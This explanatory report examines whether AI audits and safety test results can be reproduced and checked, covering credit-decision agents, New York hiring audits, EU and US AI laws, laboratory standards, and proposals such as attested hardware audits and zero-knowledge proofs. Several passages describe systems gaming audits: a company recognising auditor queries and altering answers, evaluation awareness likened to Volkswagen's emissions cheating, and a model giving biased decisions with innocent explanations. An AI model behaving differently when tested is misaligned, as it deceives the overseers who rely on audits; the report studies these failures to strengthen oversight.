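Audits of systems that make decisions about people often look backwards. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gives the example of a bank whose AI agent rejects a loan. Six months later, a federal examiner asks why. Rerunning the agent may not help, because "reproducibility" covers several questions that can have different answers:

- Does today's system give the same answer each time?
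- Does it recreate the decision the bank actually made?
- Does it go through the same steps to get there?

Han measures the first, repeatability, by running each case several times and taking the share of runs that gave the most common answer. A system that denies a loan in four runs out of five scores 0.8 for that case. On 32 invented financial cases, Claude Opus 5 gave its most common answer for the case in 959 of 960 runs.

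Reproducing old verdicts on newer releases was harder. Han ran the same 32 cases on four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case, but agreement with the original verdicts later fell to 29 of 32. Every changed verdict was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. An examiner needs to know how the bank reached the old verdicts, even if the new ones may well have been better. Anthropic had also stopped letting customers set the temperature of its newest model to zero, which removed one way of making reruns more alike.

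Systems other than language models also have this problem. Han trained a simple credit-scoring model on 5,808 real records, then retrained it on 7,745. The two versions were almost equally accurate, and each always gave the same application the same score. On 1,937 other applications, they disagreed about 23, or 1.2%. The rule was to deny credit at a risk score of 0.55 or more and to refer scores from 0.45 up to 0.55 to a person. One applicant scored 0.5580 under the old version and 0.5488 under the new one, so a denial became a referral. A bank could recreate the denial and test the reasons for it only if it had kept the old version.

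For the third question, Han built systems in which several copies of a small model, called agents, passed reports to one another before the last one decided. With ten agents, the written record of the steps changed between runs in all 32 cases, but the verdict stayed the same in seven of them. In those seven, an auditor who checked only the verdicts would have thought the system worked the same way each time. Exact wording is too strict a test, so Han also checked whether each step contained the same numbers and recommended the same actions. A quarter of cases passed with one agent, and none passed with five or more. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a longer process has more steps that can fail to match.

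### Perfectly repeatable and useless

Han tested a small language model on 32 real credit applications, of which an older scoring model had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. With its temperature at zero, the language model approved all 32 in every run and produced identical records each time. It therefore got a perfect score for repeatability, but it agreed with only 10 of the 32 earlier decisions.

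An auditor who reads "approved" in this system's records learns nothing about the applicant, because everyone gets the same answer. Han therefore adds a measure of how well a system's decisions differentiate between cases:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log k

Here pᵢ is the share of cases that received decision i, and k is the number of possible decisions. The result is 0 if every case gets the same decision and 1 if cases are split evenly among the possible decisions. The system that approves everything scores 0, and the older model's decisions score 0.997. A version with 50 agents, which denied 30 applications and referred two, scores 0.21.

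This measure detects a system that gives every applicant the same outcome, but it doesn't show whether the decisions are good. A system could assign applicants to the three outcomes at random, save the results and repeat them, and still score close to 1 on both repeatability and differentiation. An auditor also has to compare the decisions with outside evidence, such as whether similar borrowers repaid their loans.

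These experiments used small models and few cases, so they can't establish how often banks' systems fail this way. They still show that a regulator should not accept a single reproducibility score.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and information about the audit is public. New laws elsewhere will create more such audits, so it matters whether New York's results depend on the auditor.

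The audits centre on impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate (the share of its members that the tool selects) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The two work for Eticas, a company that developed software for these audits.

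The choice to include or exclude a small group can by itself change an audit's result. A hypothetical tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group, 196 of 700 from a second and 6 of 30 from a third, which makes up 1.7% of all applicants. An auditor who includes the third group reports a lowest impact ratio of 0.67, while one who excludes it reports 0.93. Both have followed the rules, and excluding the group is defensible because two more selections would have raised its ratio to 0.89. The most informative report would give the third group's ratio and explain how uncertain it is.

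Having two auditors examine the same tool independently would measure the effect of their choices, but the law requires only one audit. The available evidence is less direct. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 116 published audits. It described them as "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias", as quoted in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a job agency.

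*Applied and Filtered* also cites a 2024 survey of 391 employers, of which only 5% had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. That figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, since employers with worse results had a reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, warns policymakers about how much discretion to give the companies they regulate.

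In one case, two examiners reviewed the same 32 companies and reached different results. New York City's consumer protection department, which enforces Local Law 144, found one problem. The State Comptroller's auditors then found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's reviews as inaccurate. Both examiners were checking whether companies had obeyed the law, not whether their tools were biased. They disagreed even though establishing whether an employer has published an audit should be much easier than measuring bias.

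An audit's findings can depend more on how much of the hiring process the auditor examines than on how the auditor does the calculations. *Applied and Filtered* examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired. Women's chance of being hired was therefore about 93% of men's, and the difference was not statistically significant. An audit of final outcomes, like those in New York, would have found no problem.

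The researchers then followed applicants through each stage, including the staff's choice of keywords, the software's filtering and the shortlisting by hand. They found five disparities that were not visible in the overall figures. In shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, for example, the impact ratio was 0.786. Two auditors could reproduce each other's calculations and still disagree about this agency if only one of them examined the individual stages.

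### When the company knows who is asking

A second auditor may also agree with the first because the company deceived both. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider a company that recognises an auditor's queries and changes its answers to look fair, while treating its real users as before. They note that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. They also cite a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, carried out with Meta, whose critics found that the algorithm behaved differently before and during the research. Such a difference may not be deliberate, but it makes the result a poor guide to what users see.

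The proposed defence is for the auditor to collect, in advance, cases whose correct answers it knows. It then checks whether the company's answers are fair and about as accurate as an honest system's would be. A company that changes answers to look fair will usually get more of them wrong.

Suppose an auditor submits 500 loan applications from men and 500 from women. The company's real system approves 60% of the men and 45% of the women. To hide the gap, the company approves another 75 women. If honest systems get between 2% and 4% of such cases wrong, and this one normally gets 2% wrong, the changes push its error rate to at least 5.5% and the auditor notices. But if lending decisions are hard to predict and honest systems get 10% to 20% wrong, a system that normally gets 12% wrong would reach 19.5% at most and pass the audit.

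Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits with census data and photographs of celebrities, and found that a company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When they increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero for one easy task, recognising whether someone in a photograph was smiling. In the three other settings, a company could still hide some of the gap even in the largest audits. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise found that larger audits reduce manipulation without eliminating it. The simulations assume the worst case, in which the company sees all the queries at once and knows that they come from an auditor.

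The auditor has to keep its cases and answers secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public dataset offers no protection against manipulation. But secrecy makes the audit harder for others to check. The first auditor can share its data with a second in confidence, but by then the company has seen the questions, so the second auditor should use fresh cases, which makes its work a replication.

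Auditors can also pose as ordinary users and compare the answers they receive with those they get officially. Encarnación and colleagues' method of querying the public website from automated browsers would suit this. Audits that run inside protected hardware may eventually offer a more direct check on which model is answering. Until then, an auditor who finds a mismatch needs to know how much the answers normally vary. In the interface study, where nobody had accused OpenAI of cheating, the API and the website disagreed on 10% to 16% of answer pairs.

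## What laws and official guidance ask of AI test evidence

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York require developers to show that anyone else has reproduced their test results. The EU comes closest. Its voluntary code of practice commits developers to reproducible evaluations, and since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and test it. The American laws mostly require developers to describe what they did. Regulators of chemicals, food and cars have relied on companies' own tests for decades, and their experience shows which safeguards might work for AI.

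### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

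Article 55 requires "standardised" protocols, but it doesn't name any or require that a second laboratory be able to use them. Under an annex to the Act, providers must document their evaluation methods, criteria and results, but they may use their own methods instead of public ones. The protocols must also reflect the "state of the art", which can conflict with standardisation. Experts need time to agree on a standard, and by then testers may have found better ways to elicit what a model can do.

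The Act has more specific record-keeping rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to keep test logs, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. But the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

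### What the Code of Practice adds

Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply. The Commission explains that the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers subject to Article 55. Under that chapter, these providers should generally use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

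An appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. METR (2025) includes the same three standards in a model safety framework based on the Code. Reproducibility here means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them. This matches ACM's current definition. The Code's requirement is the clearest commitment to reproducibility in the EU and American texts. But the Code doesn't specify how close the results have to be, and a developer can call a test reproducible before anyone has tried to reproduce it.

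The Code also covers elicitation, which affects whether a reassuring test result can be trusted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities or being deceived by it, and that match what potential attackers could do.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Five is a small sample. If a tool crashed in a tenth of an agent's attempts, five random transcripts would include no crashes 59% of the time (0.9⁵), compared with 4% for 30 transcripts.

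Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. One is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, and the other is for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Developers can establish that similarity partly through comparable benchmark scores, so they could avoid an outside test by relying partly on scores that can change with the scorer. Even without an exemption, an external evaluator may run its own tests without trying to reproduce the developer's.

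Signing the Code is voluntary. In 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Providers that don't sign still have to show that they comply with Article 55, but they can choose how.

### The AI Office's power to run its own tests

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts to do the work. A regulation on how these evaluations work entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lists the access the Commission may demand, including APIs, internal access, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

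With that access, the AI Office could reproduce a developer's tests on the exact checkpoint and see whether customers get the same version. Providers that refuse the Office access face fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. METR and CAISI, by contrast, depend on what developers agree to provide.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office would normally evaluate a model later, if the provider's answers were inadequate.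 In June the EU set up a panel of 60 independent experts, which can speed this up by issuing an alert about a specific model. An alert triggers the Commission's investigative powers (The Next Web, 2026).

The AI Office has no duty to test any particular model, and 36 people can't reproduce every developer's evaluations. Its power to test models may still improve the evidence that developers submit. A developer that knows the AI Office could rerun a test has a reason to keep the checkpoint, prompts and scorer, and to avoid publishing only the best of ten runs.

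### What California's SB 53 leaves unchecked

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has the full text.

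A developer could apparently comply by writing that it had tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons, that the model stayed below the developer's own threshold, and that an outside firm had reviewed one test. The law does not require the developer to disclose the prompts, the scorer, the number of attempts or the checkpoint. The developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators but doesn't have to use any. In the law's opening findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds.

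SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported a wrong result because of an undetected bug in its scorer would probably be exempt. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security information from published documents if they describe and justify the redactions. They must keep the redacted information for five years, but this duty does not extend to logs that were never part of a published document.

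SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained two requirements that SB 53 lacks: developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to hire independent auditors every year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California could enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group also objects that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could announce that it does almost nothing about the risks the law covers. Both criticisms fit the text of the law. However, such an announcement would attract attention, which is part of the purpose of requiring disclosure.

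*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, is more favourable. It argues that governments face a dilemma, because early rules may be badly designed and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm, and that SB 53 eases it by producing evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and government bodies verify their claims. This is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues wanted.

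But SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It protects whistleblowers, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. These could reveal that a company has hidden a problem, but none lets the state rerun a test. The law also gives no state agency the AI Office's power to demand access to a model. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The law affects all three organisations.

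### New York's RAISE Act and California's new rules for auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures, report safety incidents and publish detailed documents on how they manage risks.

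The main difference is in who can add to these duties, because the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If that authority extends to test evidence, the office could, without new legislation, require developers to keep logs or report how many times they ran a test.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 2028. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. They may accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to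 Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any company to hire one of these organisations. If someone later sued a company for harm, an audit would count as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This may persuade some developers to get one, but they can choose the auditor, and a developer worried about lawsuits has little reason to pick the strictest. Late amendments removed provisions for the state to write minimum safety standards, a change the software industry group BSA welcomed. Working groups will still advise on standards. If those standards leave auditors free to use different tests, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule.

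The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they take part in its audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned this for a year after the audit, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law requires a second auditor to check the first one's findings.

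### Official guidance on benchmark tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing more detailed guidance. In January 2026, NIST's CAISI published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary, and its three parts cover choosing goals and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". It hopes the draft will advance "gold-standard science", the phrase from President Trump's executive order.

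Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability an explicit goal of testing. They argued that accuracy alone is not enough, because an average score can hide how much a model's answers change from run to run.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, proposes a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as differences in question difficulty. In its simplest form, this kind of analysis treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. According to NIST's overview, the agency tried its version on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than existing techniques. But one team's data can't show how much another team's results would differ.

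Official guidance is most developed for the tests that are easiest to repeat. The network of government institutes that ran the joint tests published a guide to automated evaluations in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide doesn't cover how to build a test, how to interpret the results, or attacks on a model's safeguards, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents. A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would need help with these subjects.

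NIST has also begun testing models on data that developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers can't train a model on the answers, and NIST can run the same test on every model. While the questions stay secret, outsiders will have to trust NIST about their quality.

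| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it demands of test evidence | Outside check of the developer's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | Standardised protocols and documentation | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Tests that others could reproduce, with sample transcripts | External evaluation with exemptions, but no required reproduction |
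| AI Act, Article 92 | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | Access to the model on request | AI Office may reproduce or replicate tests |
| SB 53 | Binding | A developer's description and summary of results | Not required |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure of how the developer manages risks | Depends partly on future rules |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | Qualifications and independence of auditors | Audit optional under SB 813 |
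| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft from January 2026; voluntary | Good practice in running and reporting benchmarks | Not required |

### How chemical regulators check company data

Chemical regulators, like AI regulators, rely on evidence from the companies they regulate. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide usually has to pay for the safety tests and submit the results. In the 1970s, US inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest toxicology laboratories, had fabricated data. A jury convicted three of its former executives in 1983. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced rules for good laboratory practice (GLP), and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own version in 1981.

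Under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), one named scientist takes responsibility for each study and approves a written plan before it begins. Staff record the raw data as they collect it and note every departure from the plan. A quality assurance team with no role in the study inspects it. Afterwards the laboratory archives the plan, the data and usually a sample of the substance. Government inspectors seldom repeat the experiment, but they can compare the final report with the raw data and reconstruct what the laboratory did.

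OECD countries also agreed in 1981 that if a laboratory in one country follows GLP and the OECD's published test guidelines, regulators in the others must accept its data for their assessments. Each government still draws its own conclusions from the data. Some non-members, including India and Singapore, have joined the agreement. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies about €309 million a year, mostly by avoiding duplicate tests. It also spares many laboratory animals.

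GLP makes fraud and carelessness easier to detect, but it doesn't ensure that a test is valid. In a 2009 article, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues criticised the FDA for relying on two industry-funded GLP studies that found no harm from low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Many academic studies that didn't follow GLP had found harm. The critics, some of whom had done the academic research themselves, argued that the industry studies were too insensitive to detect the effects in question, however good their records were. In 2023, the EU's food safety agency considered a broader range of studies and cut its safe daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, but Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed with its methods.

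An AI regulator that accepted only tests with complete records would make the same mistake. It would also favour developers, because they can afford to keep such records.

### How laboratories measure their disagreements

ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and impartiality, and accredits it for particular tests. Accreditation to measure lead in water doesn't cover measuring pesticides in food. A laboratory must show that its methods work, estimate its margin of error and compare its results with those of other laboratories. Its records must be detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original.

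When an accredited laboratory declares that a product passes or fails, it must state its decision rule, meaning how it accounted for the margin of error. With such a rule, the two laboratories that found 8 and 12 unsafe answers in 200 would have known in advance how to treat a result near the 5% limit.

Another standard, ISO 5725, describes how to measure disagreement between laboratories. Several laboratories apply the same written method to identical samples, and each repeats the test several times. In this standard, "repeatability" means variation within one laboratory under the same conditions, and "reproducibility" means variation across laboratories that use their own staff and equipment. This kind of reproducibility falls somewhere between reproduction and replication in ACM's terms, because the laboratories share a method but not a complete setup.

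Suppose five laboratories use the same written instructions to test the same checkpoint, three times each. They measure the percentage of unsafe answers:

| Laboratory | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| B | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| C | 5.8% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| D | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| E | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Within each laboratory, the standard deviation is s = 0.2 points. The five averages vary much more, with a variance of 0.88. A small part of that comes from random variation between runs, so ISO 5725 subtracts s² ÷ 3, or about 0.01, to get a variance between laboratories of about 0.87. The total variance for a single run by any laboratory is

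0.04 + 0.87 = 0.91

Its square root, 0.95 points, is almost five times the standard deviation within a laboratory. Two single runs should differ by no more than 2.8 times the relevant standard deviation 95% of the time. That limit is about 0.6 points for runs in the same laboratory and 2.7 points for runs in different ones.

Laboratory B found less than 5% in every run and would be confident that the model passes, while Laboratory C would be just as confident that it fails. Neither could discover this disagreement by rerunning its own test. Five laboratories give only a rough estimate of the variation between laboratories, and ISO 5725 suggests using 8 to 15.

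Laboratories can disagree widely even in mature fields. In 1980, the FDA chemist William Horwitz and colleagues compared many trials of this kind in food analysis and found that the typical standard deviation between laboratories was about 16% of the measured value for substances at one part per million, and about 45% at one part per billion. Regulators can still enforce limits on contaminants because they know roughly how much laboratories disagree and can allow for it. AI regulators have no comparable figures for most safety tests.

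### What would carry over to AI

The record-keeping rules would transfer easily to AI testing. A saved checkpoint corresponds to the archived chemical sample, the logs to the raw data, and a preregistered analysis to the study plan. An inspector could check whether a developer had reported every run and whether the tested checkpoint was the one it released. These rules govern how a laboratory works, so new models would not make them outdated.

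Comparisons between laboratories would also work. Before testing a closed model, laboratories could run the same test on an open one and find out why their results differed. When the US, UK and Singapore institutes did something similar in 2024, the standard deviation of their mathematics scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9 after Singapore corrected its setup. Three laboratories are too few for a reliable estimate, but the exercise removed most of the disagreement and required little more than reading each other's code and logs.

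Validating test methods is harder. A new OECD test guideline can take years, because laboratories have to show that the method gives consistent results and detects the harm in question. That work is worthwhile when the guideline is then used for decades, but an AI test that challenges one frontier model may be too easy for its successor a few months later. Regulators could instead validate the parts of a test that last longer, such as a scorer's definition of a harmful answer, and set an expiry date for the rest. They would still have to recheck the scorer on each new model, because its error rates can change.

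Chemists can check a method's accuracy on a sample known to contain a certain amount of lead. AI testers have no equivalent, because nobody knows the true danger of any frontier model. Researchers could train a flaw into a model and see which laboratories found it, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Unlike a chemical, an AI model can be trained on a published benchmark, so cars are a closer comparison. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. The cars repeatedly passed in properly run laboratories, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. Evaluation awareness could mislead an AI regulator in the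 same way, even if no developer intended it.

Red-teaming fits these standards least well. ISO 5725 assumes that every laboratory follows the same procedure, but a good attacker changes tactics after each failure. Two teams that attacked the same model in identical ways would agree but miss the same weaknesses. Regulators could require GLP-style records of what each team tried and how long it spent. They could then count a serious weakness as a finding even if only one team found it, and they should not average the teams' results.

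Mutual acceptance of test data would be premature for AI, although it would appeal to developers, who would like to test a model once and have every government accept the results. Chemical regulators can accept a foreign laboratory's data because laboratories have already compared results using the same method. If the American and British institutes had accepted Singapore's first mathematics score in 2024, nobody would have discovered the problem with its setup.

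## Proposals for making AI evidence checkable

A chemical inspector can visit a laboratory and compare its report with its raw data. AI models are harder to inspect because developers want to keep them secret, auditors want to keep their tests secret, and some results would be dangerous to publish. Some of the solutions researchers have proposed use cryptography or special hardware, and others change what researchers and companies have to disclose.

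Many of the proposals come from participants in two ICML workshops on technical AI governance. Eight researchers, including Lisa Soder, Ben Bucknall and Anka Reuel, ran the first in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. The contributors listed in ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) include Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, and teams with proposals for running tests inside protected hardware and for retiring flawed benchmarks. The second workshop followed in Seoul in July 2026. Soder and Wei argued in their proposal for it, *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, that the field lacked a regular venue. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes six MIRI papers at the second workshop, most of them about how countries could verify limits on AI. One, on reproducing a model's outputs exactly, won the best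 paper award.

### Tests inside protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, consider a developer that won't hand over its model and an auditor that won't hand over its test. They propose that both use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran on which inputs. An audit has five steps:

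1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the prompts.
2. The protected machine starts up and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, which the developer and the auditor check before they send anything.
3. The developer encrypts its model and sends it to the machine. The auditor does the same with the test, so neither sees the other's secrets.
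4. The machine runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents malicious code in the model or the test from tampering with the rest of the process.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model, the test program and the prompts. The machine publishes this statement in a public log.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The log can therefore identify the model and the test without revealing either.

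Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's protected machines had limited memory and could not use GPUs, the chips that normally run language models. The researchers therefore compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed model on a GPU:

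| | Protected machine | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The protection slowed the model by only about 10%, but it required a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Running the model without a GPU raised the cost much more. The paper says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that ratio matches the cost of the ordinary processor without the protection. By the paper's figures, the protected machine cost about 48 times as much as a GPU.

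At these speeds, a test with 500 prompts and 200-token answers would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes, though it would still cost less than $6. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. But in 2025 such GPUs could not work together on one model, so the largest models would not fit on them.

### What a signed score proves

If the developer's 94% refusal rate came from a machine like this, the attestation would prove that this scoring program, run on these 500 prompts and this model, counted 470 refusals. The developer could not have invented the figure or substituted a more cautious model for the one named in the log.

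But the attestation would not prove that the test was valid. A scorer that counts apologies as refusals would still produce 94%, and the signature on that result would be genuine. Outsiders can't inspect the secret prompts, so the regulator has to examine the test properly in the first step.

The attestation also doesn't show which model customers are using. Bucknall raised this problem at a policy conference in March 2026, according to FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). For instance, a company may use a compressed version at busy times without telling anyone.

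Schnabl and colleagues propose a separate procedure for checking that customers get answers from the audited model. The company answers customers from a protected machine that loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to that model and its audit score. The company would have to run its whole product this way, so the overhead would apply to every answer and not just during the audit.

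The company leaves another gap if it audits a compressed copy but releases the full model. The hardware can certify that the copy came from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues treat auditing the copy as a valid approximation of auditing the full model. But the two versions' accuracy on general knowledge differed by 7.5 points, which the researchers attribute to compression and a limit on text length. Refusal rates might differ too, so a regulator should require a test of the version that customers get.

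Everyone involved must also trust Amazon, which makes the hardware. Researchers have found several ways to attack protected hardware from different makers. Running the same audit on several makers' machines would make a false score easier to spot, but it would also give a thief more chances to steal the model or the prompts.

A developer might also try to hide a bad result. Schnabl and colleagues do not consider attackers who block communication, so whoever controls the network could perhaps stop a low score from reaching the log. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the log to record the start of every audit, which would make a missing result visible.

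### Mathematical proofs and exact reruns

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a hardware maker. They let someone prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data they used. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), which was also on the Vancouver programme, applies them to a bank that has to explain why its model rejected a loan application.

A dishonest bank could make its decisions with a biased model and generate its explanations with a harmless one. To prevent this, ExpProof requires the bank to publish a commitment, a code that reveals nothing about the model but stops the bank from changing it later. When someone applies for a loan, the bank's software creates hundreds of slightly altered copies of the application and records the model's decision on each to work out which details mattered most. The bank and the applicant both contribute to the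 random numbers that determine the alterations, so the bank can't choose convenient ones. The applicant receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

With the standard version of this method, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. But the neural networks in these experiments had fewer than 1,000 weights, while Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion. Another limit is that ExpProof proves explanations rather than benchmark scores. Other researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs of test results, but Schnabl and colleagues say that approach is orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

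Like an attestation, a proof shows only that someone followed a procedure. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train one model to make biased decisions and also produce innocent-looking explanations. The applicant would then be misled even though the proof was valid.

An auditor with permission to run the model can repeat the calculation and compare the outputs. Different chips round numbers differently, so auditors have usually had to accept an approximate match, which leaves room for cheating. A paper by Naci Cankaya showed that most of this variation comes from how a developer arranges its hardware and software. According to MIRI, an auditor who knows those details can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

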